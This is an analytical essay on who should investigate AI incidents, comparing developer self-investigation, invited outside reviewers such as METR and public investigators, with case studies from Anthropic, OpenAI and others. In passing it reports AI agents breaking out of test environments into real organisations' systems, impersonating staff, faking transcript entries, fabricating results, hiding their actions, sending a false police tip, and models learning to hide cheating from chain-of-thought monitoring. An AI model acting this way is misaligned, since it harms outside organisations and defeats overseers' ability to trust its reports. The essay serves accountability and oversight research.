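# Who should investigate AI incidents when the investigators built the system

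## What an incident investigation involves and what makes a reviewer independent

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside its limits in a way that could have caused harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models, during cybersecurity exercises, had reached the open internet and broken into the live systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had almost everything an investigator would want: the logs of what the models did, the models themselves, their training records, and the staff who understood all of it. Anyone outside the company had to ask Anthropic what had happened.

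The developer is the company that built and trained the model involved in an incident. In a self-investigation, the developer examines its own failure and writes a postmortem covering what happened, why, and what will change. It can also bring in an invited reviewer, an outsider who sees only what the developer agrees to show. The third option is a public investigator, a state body that can investigate without the developer's consent and compel evidence, as accident boards do in aviation. All three arrangements have defenders, and they should be judged by whether they produce a faithful account of the incident.

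An account of an incident is faithful if the investigators find the relevant events, state them correctly, explain their causes (including the organisation's own decisions) and say what remains unknown. They can meet some of these conditions and fail others. They might time a break-in to the minute but miss another from the month before. They might list every event but explain only the model's behaviour, without saying who approved the exercise or why nobody was watching. Even if they get all of this right, they mislead readers if they present a guess about the cause as a finding.

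Definitions of an incident differ on whether near misses count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes them. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, uses "incident" only for events that led to harm and calls near misses hazards. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the OECD's definition but applies its method to hazards too. A model that escapes its test environment and damages nothing is only a hazard under the OECD's definition, so a rule that covered only incidents would leave it uninvestigated.

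### From detection to publication

An investigation has six stages: detecting the incident, setting the scope, gathering evidence, explaining what happened, proposing remedies and publishing. A reviewer with a stake in the outcome can bias any of them without lying. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) takes this point from forensic science, where even well-intentioned experts turned out to need safeguards against bias. A stake in the outcome can change what an expert notices, what she examines next and how she reports it.

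Detecting AI incidents often means searching very large numbers of logs. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It missed a batch in that review, and found the batch and a fourth intrusion in it only while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Investigators have to decide when to stop searching, and those who hope to find nothing more have a reason to stop early.

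An investigation's scope is the set of questions, dates and systems that the investigators may examine. If it covers only events from the day of a break-in onward, it excludes training decisions made months earlier, and the report can miss the cause even if everything in it is accurate. Scope also depends on the investigation's purpose. Wei and Heim note that incident reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people do not volunteer mistakes they expect to be fined for.

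Ezell and colleagues want developers to provide logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Whoever picks the sample has a good deal of influence over the finding. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, distinguish who could have altered a record from what the record covers. If a program stops reading a file at its size limit, a digital signature can prove that nobody has tampered with the result, but the result is still evidence about only the first part of the file. They recommend that every important record include whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the collector left out and why.

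Explaining why an incident happened leaves the investigator even more discretion. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors (training and design), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent met) and cognitive errors (how the agent misread the situation or chose badly). Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden malicious instructions and then sends a user's private data to a stranger. Both the page and the developer's failure to filter what the agent reads caused the leak. The developer could truthfully name only the page and add it to a blocklist, which is easier than fixing the product and perhaps apologizing for the missing filter.

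Cost influences remedies in the same way, and so does what happens to an unwelcome recommendation. In *Independence and Safety*, an essay on robotaxis, Koopman asks whether a negative assessment is a veto, a list of things to fix before release, or advice that management can ignore. Publishing the findings then involves choices about wording, emphasis and timing. For this stage, Kalkar and colleagues usefully propose that "insufficient evidence" should count as a valid finding, with the missing material listed. Otherwise a company can gain by withholding documents that would have counted against it.

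### Transcripts, chains of thought and causes

Most of the evidence in an AI incident is text. The models involved are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of writing to produce text. A developer turns one into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a browser or a command line, so that it can take actions. The log of one run, called a transcript, contains the model's reasoning, its actions and the results it received. Investigators rely heavily on the reasoning, or chain of thought, which the model writes before it acts, though it may not reflect everything that drives the behaviour. The developer's own training can make the chain of thought less useful. In research that Ezell and colleagues cite, strong penalties for reasoning about cheating could lead models to hide the cheating.

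An engineer can usually reproduce a software bug, trace it to a faulty line of code, change that line and confirm that the fix works. A language model's behaviour can't be traced to a faulty line because it comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training. Part of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the developer's training process rewards the model for some results and not others. The model may also behave differently when it is run twice from the same point.

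So investigators have to infer the cause indirectly. Anthropic used four methods in its assessment of the intrusions, published in September 2026. Its researchers read the model's chain of thought, and they cut transcripts off partway to question the model. They also edited transcripts, for instance by adding signs that the target was real, and reran the model to see whether it acted differently. Finally, they used interpretability tools, which are meant to translate a model's internal activity into words. None of these methods is reliable. The interpretability tools sometimes produce false descriptions, and an edited transcript only approximates the original situation. Answers to questions change with the framing. One model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its replies, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. The researchers trust the chain of thought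 and the follow-up answers most because they have the most experience with them, even though both depend on the model reporting its reasons honestly. They also searched the training data for the origin of the behaviour that worried them most, but found no definitive root cause.

The same is true of incidents other than break-ins. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it flatter its users. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company's best explanation was that several changes that "had looked beneficial individually" may have combined to cause the flattery.

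METR published a proposal on 28 July 2026 for how outsiders could investigate such cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigators would run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing part of the training data to see what changes in the model. This is the closest equivalent to an engineer changing a line of code to see what happens, and it requires the developer's data and a lot of computing power. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

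Investigators cannot assume the transcript is accurate either. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though apparently only in small experiments.

### Kinds of independence

A reviewer can be independent of at least six different things, so it is more useful to ask which of these a reviewer is independent of than to ask only whether the reviewer is independent.

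The least demanding kind of independence is from the team that built the system. ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, grades it by whether the reviewer is another person, someone from outside the team, or someone from outside the department. All of them can still work for the same company, so independence from management is a separate matter. Koopman imagines an assessor who reports to the head of engineering, who earns a large bonus if the product ships on time and has promised to fire anyone who refuses to sign off. Moving the assessor to another department helps little if the chief executive also wants the product to ship on that date.

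Financial interests can bias an assessor even when nobody pressures them, for example if a delay would wipe out a few million dollars of their stock options. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. It doesn't exclude all experts with such ties, because too few qualified people might remain. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop evaluators from selling repair work to the companies they evaluate.

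A reviewer has independent access to evidence when they can choose what to look at, rather than receive a selection. With AI, independence also applies to the reviewer's tools. An AI auditor that runs on the same family of models as the system under audit is likely to share its blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat this as a separate question from who controls the auditor and who could have altered the evidence.

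A reviewer's independence also depends on who controls the text. A developer with a redaction right can remove material from an outside reviewer's report before publication. It may have good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or withholding details that would help an attacker, but readers cannot check them. The last factor is the power to compel companies to provide information, which invited reviewers do not have. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluation of AI currently depends on the goodwill of a few companies. They propose an arbitration body that could make binding decisions when a company refuses a request for information.

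The reviewers of the Hugging Face attack, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, were independent in some ways but not in others. They had not built the models and did not answer to OpenAI's managers. METR took no fee, but it accepted free credit for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 of it. The reviewers read some 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The agents that helped them read ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. OpenAI set the dates, excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from the review, and could redact anything non-public. METR adds in a footnote that the reviewers worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders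 in future. Reviewers who could compel evidence would have had less reason to worry about this. The reviewers write that the worry affected judgment calls in the drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

Ghanem and Al-Bander would score such an audit from 0 to 3 on each of control of the auditor, shared AI components and integrity of evidence, and take the lowest score as its grade. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets a zero if they run the audited company's model on the system's own account of itself. This rule is sensible for a certificate that someone might cheat to get, but it seems too severe for a postmortem, where even a compromised reviewer may report something true and a reader's trust should depend on what the reviewer reports.

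### What a clean report is worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that a serious fault by the developer caused 100 of 200 incidents. An outside investigator reports a real fault 80% of the time. An insider, who either looks less hard or softens the findings, does so 40% of the time. Both wrongly report a fault in 5% of the incidents where there was none. The outsider then reports 80 real faults and 5 false ones, and clears the developer in the other 115 incidents, 20 of them wrongly. The insider reports 40 real faults and 5 false ones, and clears the developer in the other 155, 60 of them wrongly.

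| Invented figures | Outsider | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault before any report | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a fault after a clean report | 17% | 39% |
| Chance of a fault after a report of fault | 94% | 89% |

An insider's admission of a fault is therefore nearly as informative as an outsider's finding, but a clean report from an insider is much less informative, since it lowers the chance of a fault only from 50% to 39%.

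This comparison depends on the insider and the outsider having the same false-alarm rate, which may be unfair to the insider, since companies have little reason to admit to faults they did not commit. If the insider's false-alarm rate falls to 1%, an admission puts the chance of a fault at 98%, higher than the outsider's finding does. An outsider who builds a reputation on finding faults could raise more false alarms, and at a rate of 20%, a finding of fault would be right only 80% of the time. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish their detection and false-alarm rates together because an auditor who flags everything would have a perfect detection rate.

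Ghanem and Al-Bander's own model has a similar structure. It assumes that an internal team reports a fault with probability 0.6, so when the other parts of the audit are at their best grade, the team reports 60% of the doctored duplicate invoices that the audited system missed. An outside firm paid by the company reports 90%, and an auditor appointed by a regulator reports all of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose these inputs and did not measure them, so the percentages, like the invented ones above, are not evidence about real auditors.

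Real postmortems also contain more than one finding. A developer may admit that it misconfigured a network but skip over how it trained the model. The admission deserves belief, but on the training, a reader should give the postmortem no more weight than any other insider's report that found no fault.

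## The case for letting the builders investigate

Software companies usually leave the investigation of a failure to the engineers who run the system, and AI developers have continued the practice. The US government has so far accepted this. In October 2026 three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that leaves developers to investigate incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the agencies want developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, look for root causes and write a report.

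People who defend this arrangement usually argue first that the builders know the system best. John Allspaw, an engineering executive at the online marketplace Etsy, wrote in *Learning from Failure at Etsy* (2012) that engineers who have made a mistake are "the most expert in their own error" and should have a large part in working out the remedy. An AI developer similarly knows what went into a model and when it shipped each change, and it can rerun the model or search confidential training data without asking anyone. When Anthropic widened its search for intrusions, it scanned about 481 million transcripts that an outside reviewer would have had to negotiate for access to.

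The developer also has to repair the system, which tests the explanation, because a fault tends to come back if the engineers were wrong about its cause. This test works less well for language models. The behaviour that worried Anthropic most is rarer in its newer models, even though Anthropic never found the cause.

Insiders can also start at once. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on Thursday 23 July 2026, stopped all of them that day and had found three intrusions by the next, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On the Monday it notified the organisations whose systems its models had broken into. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. But starting quickly only helps once somebody has spotted the problem. Hoefer recounts that a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in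 July, but Anthropic did not detect it until late September and the police did not hear about it until early October.

The argument from candour is that engineers may tell colleagues things they would not tell an outsider. Allspaw describes a cycle that begins when a company punishes an engineer for a mistake. Engineers stop trusting management and leave out details to protect themselves. Managers then know less about how people actually do the work, weaknesses stay hidden, and more errors follow. An outside investigator who may publish findings or punish people could set off the same cycle. Hoefer points out that a frank report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time would also be useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. The think tank GovAI wants independent investigations of serious incidents, but in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) it also proposes trying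 out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.

Staff at AI companies have reason to be careful about talking to outsiders. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), describes how OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an evaluator investigating the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. One of them says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. If he is right, people at OpenAI may well speak more freely to colleagues than to outsiders, but this is a poor reason to leave the investigation to their employer, because the employer is the source of the punishment they fear.

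### How a blameless postmortem works

Engineers address the fear of punishment with the blameless postmortem. The standard description is *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering, the company's name for keeping large services running. Google traces the idea to healthcare and aviation. For much the same reason, hospitals hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where clinicians discuss deaths and complications among their own patients.

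Before anything breaks, a company decides which events will require a postmortem. Google's list includes downtime that users notice, any data loss, and monitoring failures, which usually mean a person had to find the problem by hand. Anyone with a stake in an event can also ask for a postmortem. Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for a team to decide later that its own outage was too small to write up.

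Next, the people involved build a timeline. At Etsy they do this together in a meeting, according to the company's page on *Blameless problem solving*. Allspaw wants each engineer to say what they did and when, what they saw, what they had expected and assumed, and what they thought was going on at each point. No log records the expectations and assumptions, and an engineer afraid of being fired would leave them out.

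The group then looks for contributing factors. Allspaw assumes that whatever people did made sense to them at the time, so the group tries to find out why. Suppose an engineer deletes the wrong database. Rather than just tell her to be more careful, Allspaw would keep investigating until he learned, say, that the two databases had nearly identical names and that the deletion tool didn't require confirmation. He calls this explanation the "second story", and it should lead investigators from the person to weaknesses deeper in the organisation.

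Finally, the group lists the repairs and gives each one an owner. Medrano Llama (2022), in a conference talk, reproduces Google's worked example, in which an imaginary Shakespeare search service goes down for 66 minutes after scholars discover a new sonnet. The service had a resource leak that did little harm until traffic became exceptionally heavy. The postmortem is marked complete while the action items are still in progress, so someone has to keep following up on them. Senior engineers review the draft and check, among other things, whether the root cause goes deep enough. The team then shares the document widely inside the company and files it with the other postmortems.

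The writers must explain the incident without "indicting any individual or team". They assume that everyone "had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had". The process isn't anonymous and doesn't let people off. Allspaw argues that engineers who feel safe become more willing to be held accountable. *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* reports that some engineers at Etsy emailed the whole company to describe their own mistakes. Google describes an engineer who took down a critical service for four minutes and got two small bonuses from colleagues and applause from thousands of staff. His mistake was easy to applaud because he had undone it almost immediately. Google also credits its postmortems with fewer outages, but the chapter gives no figures for this.

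### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update is among the best evidence that an AI developer can apply this method to itself in public. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) criticised the company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, as "relatively thin". On 2 May OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison compared to a good outage postmortem.

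In the longer account, OpenAI explained that it had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the new reward and its other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

OpenAI also described the warnings it had received before release. The standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who tried it by hand had said that it "felt" slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for a while. The company released the model because of the user data. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it wrote, and it promised to block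 future releases based on testers' impressions, even when the numbers looked good.

Nobody outside could have known about the testers' doubts, and OpenAI's account of them is easy to believe because the company had little to gain by inventing experts whom it then overruled. The rest of its explanation is harder to assess because OpenAI did not publish the weights of the different rewards, the test results or the testers' notes. Outsiders couldn't tell how much the thumbs-up data mattered, or whether "slightly off" fairly summarized a vague unease or softened a sharper complaint. The company wrote "we decided" without saying who decided. It gave the users' approval as its reason and didn't discuss whether a deadline or a competitor influenced the decision. To its credit, it called its explanation an "early assessment" and worded it as a belief.

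### Anthropic's three bugs

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three overlapping bugs, which it describes in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The bugs were in the systems that serve the model to users, so its engineers could trace them like ordinary software bugs.

One bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic raised this to 16% at the peak on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

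That last bug is a good argument for using insiders. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for an occasional fault in how Claude picked its words. They removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault, which appeared or disappeared depending on what else the machine was doing and whether the debugging tools were switched on. An outsider would have had to learn about the eight-month-old workaround before they could begin to understand the deeper fault.

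Anthropic was open about how it had missed all three. In a passage that Willison quotes, it said its tests "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed. When complaints increased sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change made that day.

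The account also got worse for the company as the investigation continued. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's running log of the incident, lists two bugs in its 9 September entry, both resolved, one affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Three days later Anthropic added another affected model. The 17 September postmortem reports the third bug and the 16% peak, and gives 18 September as the date the routing fix would reach the last servers. Supporters of self-investigation can fairly cite this as a case of insiders correcting themselves in public.

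Anthropic published so much that other engineers could criticise the repair. The trade site InfoQ quoted one of them, Mike Hearn, in *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). He noticed that the published test for the compiler bug printed its results but didn't check them automatically.

But Anthropic also wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Many customers cared more about this than about compilers, and they had some reason to be suspicious, since Anthropic's head of reliability had acknowledged capacity problems through much of July and August. Only Anthropic had the records needed to prove the statement true or false, and the percentages came from those same records.

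### Whom the rule protects

A rule against blame protects the engineer who typed the wrong command, who may then have no reason to hide anything. But the company still has an interest in giving readers a mild explanation, because it has to consider lawsuits, sales and perhaps a share price.

Inside Google this matters less, because the readers of a postmortem are colleagues who can comment on the draft, ask to see the evidence and object that the root-cause analysis stops too soon. Most readers of a postmortem that a company publishes can do none of this. Presuming good intentions helps get colleagues talking, but in a public report it assumes an answer to one of the questions readers care about most, whether managers knowingly took a risk. Google's rule covers teams as well as individuals, so it also covers the group that approves a release.

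Allspaw could rightly answer that his method, done properly, leads investigators to management, since the second story is about weaknesses in the organisation. But a company has no obligation to publish that story once its engineers have found it. In its July 2026 report on the intrusions, Anthropic invoked "a blameless postmortem culture" and promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It also judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, a judgment it revised about six weeks later.

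### What keeps a company honest

Defenders reply that a company can't publish whatever it likes, because other people have evidence too. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes a case from October 2026. The evaluation firm Trajectory Labs had given AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they tried to break in and impersonated staff. Both organisations published accounts on the same day, though no law required it. Trajectory even disclosed that its oversight had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave. Neely, a consultant, thinks "the certainty that the other party would publish" kept them honest. He admits that two reports are little evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

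Customers can play the same part. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful and careless. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. On 23 April Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the decline to three changes the company had made: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that made the model lose its earlier reasoning, and a new instruction that limited the text between actions to 25 words. Neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product had reproduced the problems at first, and it thanked the users whose reports and examples "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". A blogger, rentierdigital, writes in *Claude Code Was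 Broken for 6 Weeks* that an AI director at the chipmaker AMD had filed an analysis of 6,852 sessions three weeks before the admission.

Customers can use evidence to get an explanation out of a company, but here it also took weeks of complaints, cancelled subscriptions and bad press. Their evidence could not establish the company's motives. Many users suspected Anthropic of rationing its computing power, and all three changes would have cut the amount of text the model processed or wrote if they had worked as designed. Anthropic denied degrading its models on purpose and gave other reasons for the changes, chiefly speed, but it also told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure.

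Customers are sometimes wrong, too. According to The Decoder, when users made similar complaints in 2024, Anthropic investigated and reported no widespread problem, and some of those users later felt that performance had returned to normal. Anthropic may have been right, but outsiders can't tell an accurate denial from a false one.

The reply is weakest for the incidents that matter most, because the other party may not know about them and so can't publish. Customers don't see what a model does during training or in a company's internal tests, and the victims of Anthropic's intrusions hadn't noticed them. Turner, Scorah and Koch write that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it.

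This reply is also in tension with the argument from candour. Defenders of self-investigation say that people hide their mistakes when they expect punishment, but they also rely on the threat of lost customers and a damaged reputation to keep companies honest. If fear of punishment keeps engineers quiet, it presumably does the same to chief executives. Defenders can say that a company caught hiding a failure will suffer more than one that confesses, but this gives companies a reason to confess only if they expect to be caught.

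### What the view predicts

If the builders are the right people to investigate, they should find most serious failures themselves, and anyone who later searches the same records should find little of importance that they missed. Anthropic's 2025 bugs count somewhat against this, since its customers noticed the problems before its tests detected them.

The builders' explanations of what the software did and what managers decided should hold up when an outsider sees the same evidence. When the builders get something wrong, they should correct it without waiting for someone else to find the mistake, even if the correction makes the company look worse.

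## The case for outside reviewers invited by the developer

Outsiders can check the builders' account only if they see the same evidence, and at present they usually need the developer's permission. Supporters of invited review accept that condition and agree that insiders know the system best, but they want someone with less at stake to go through the same records and publish separately. METR has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so its experience is a good test of the idea.

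### What METR would investigate

METR wants investigators to begin with the agents' behaviour, according to The Decoder's description of its July 2026 proposal. They would establish which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. They would trace how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident, and check whether the agents actively deceived people or whether separate copies of a model worked together. They would also ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances.

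METR then wants to know where the behaviour came from. Investigators would try to trace it to particular reinforcement learning runs that rewarded it, and find out whether it appeared suddenly. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably deal with the cause.

Each kind of access METR asks for helps answer some of these questions. With complete transcripts, investigators can reconstruct what an agent did. To find out what it would have done if, say, the target had been a hospital, they need to run the model themselves in similar situations. Interviews with staff can cover what nobody wrote down, such as why a safeguard was off.

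To look for the origin of the behaviour, investigators would use a language model to classify the training data. It would read one record at a time and answer a fixed question, such as whether the agent broke out of its test environment. Investigators could then count how often similar incidents had happened during training. A high count would suggest training as a possible cause, but it wouldn't prove that those records caused the later behaviour. Investigators could test this with an ablation, which means retraining the model without those records. If the retrained model doesn't break out, the records probably contributed to the behaviour.

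Because a full investigation is slow, METR suggests narrower ones first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

METR's main questions, as The Decoder reports them, are mostly about the model and don't cover the organisation's decisions, such as who approved the exercise and whether anyone had warned against it. A faithful account has to include those decisions too, and investigators who interview staff could ask about them.

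An outsider can also compare companies, which a developer can't do because it doesn't have its rivals' records. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and a lot of confidential information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped their test environments, fabricated results, or tried to hide what they had done. An engineer who sees one such escape at her own company might reasonably look for a mistake peculiar to that company. If it happens at several companies, she should also suspect the training methods they share.

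### How Anthropic's terms changed

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company makes its case about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic and METR had to settle what the reviewers could see and who controlled the text, even though these reviews were not incident investigations.

The earliest of these reviews was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by working against people on their own initiative. It gave a small team at METR the unredacted report and a draft of its own internal review. METR sent back a checklist of assumptions its judgment would depend on, including that Anthropic hadn't penalised the model for suspicious reasoning in its chain of thought.

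Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, but the episode is a good example of how an outsider helps, because Anthropic could have checked at any time and did so when someone else needed to rely on the answer.

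METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to see whether theirs matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had managed only one such interview by publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview is weak reassurance. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, in effect, had gone into the newer models.

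Because of a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information but would not need to approve the conclusions. Anthropic made no changes. It had also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in its own report, and METR found them justified on balance.

By October 2026, METR and Anthropic were changing the terms of their work together. METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October, and the next day Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would instead let outsiders see the information and publish their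 reasoned conclusions.

A review under the old terms came out five days later. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but did neither. METR made small changes after feedback from Anthropic, but none to its conclusions.

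METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, includes the new terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Under the approach it had published on 14 October, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR does not list a veto among Anthropic's rights.

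| Review | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's control over the text | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to questions, one interview to check them | Review before publication | Changed nothing |
| 20 October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Could veto publication or redact any part | Redacted nothing |
| 5 November 2026 | Eleven weeks at the company, internal data, about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

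Dropping the veto would be a real improvement, because a company with a veto can allow favourable reviews and block the others, and readers will not miss a review they never knew about. Anthropic had already made it harder to block a review quietly by announcing on 15 October that METR would publish its results, since people would ask about them if they did not appear.

But almost everything that makes employee-like access valuable is non-public, so a right to redact non-public information covers nearly all the evidence METR went in to see.

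### What Anthropic removed in November

In the November assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

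METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic described the redactions as aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. The table has limits, because METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

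The missing evidence matters more because readers can interpret the published evidence in more than one way. Using Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark score, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. The estimate was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR adds that much of the confidential evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of this material, although METR and Anthropic researchers were themselves very unsure about it.

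Anthropic does not seem to have used its right to redact to hide embarrassing conclusions. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

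METR had read both the public and private versions of that risk report, which dates from August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate, but it made Anthropic sound surer than it was, and only someone who had read both versions could notice this.

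OpenAI had the same right to redact non-public information from METR's review of the Hugging Face attack. In a statement that beSpacific (2026) reposted, METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The difference may be due to the subject as much as the company. The review at OpenAI mostly covered what agents had done over one week, while the assessment at Anthropic covered how the company improves its models, which its competitors would want to know.

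This is a bad sign for the second half of METR's July proposal. A developer can usually let investigators publish what an agent did to somebody else's server, but the reinforcement learning that taught the agent to do it may be among the developer's most valuable secrets. Under the November terms, an investigator who traced a break-in to a particular training method might be able to publish only that training was the cause, so other developers using that method would not learn that they should stop.

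### A request from Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. He gave the company a week to send it or explain each redaction, as Faisal reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (2026).

Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), White's only stated reason for all the redactions was that the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that withholding the material made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The letter describes this as a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

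Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material out of print, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. This is a good answer to the reason White gave, since Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR confidentially.

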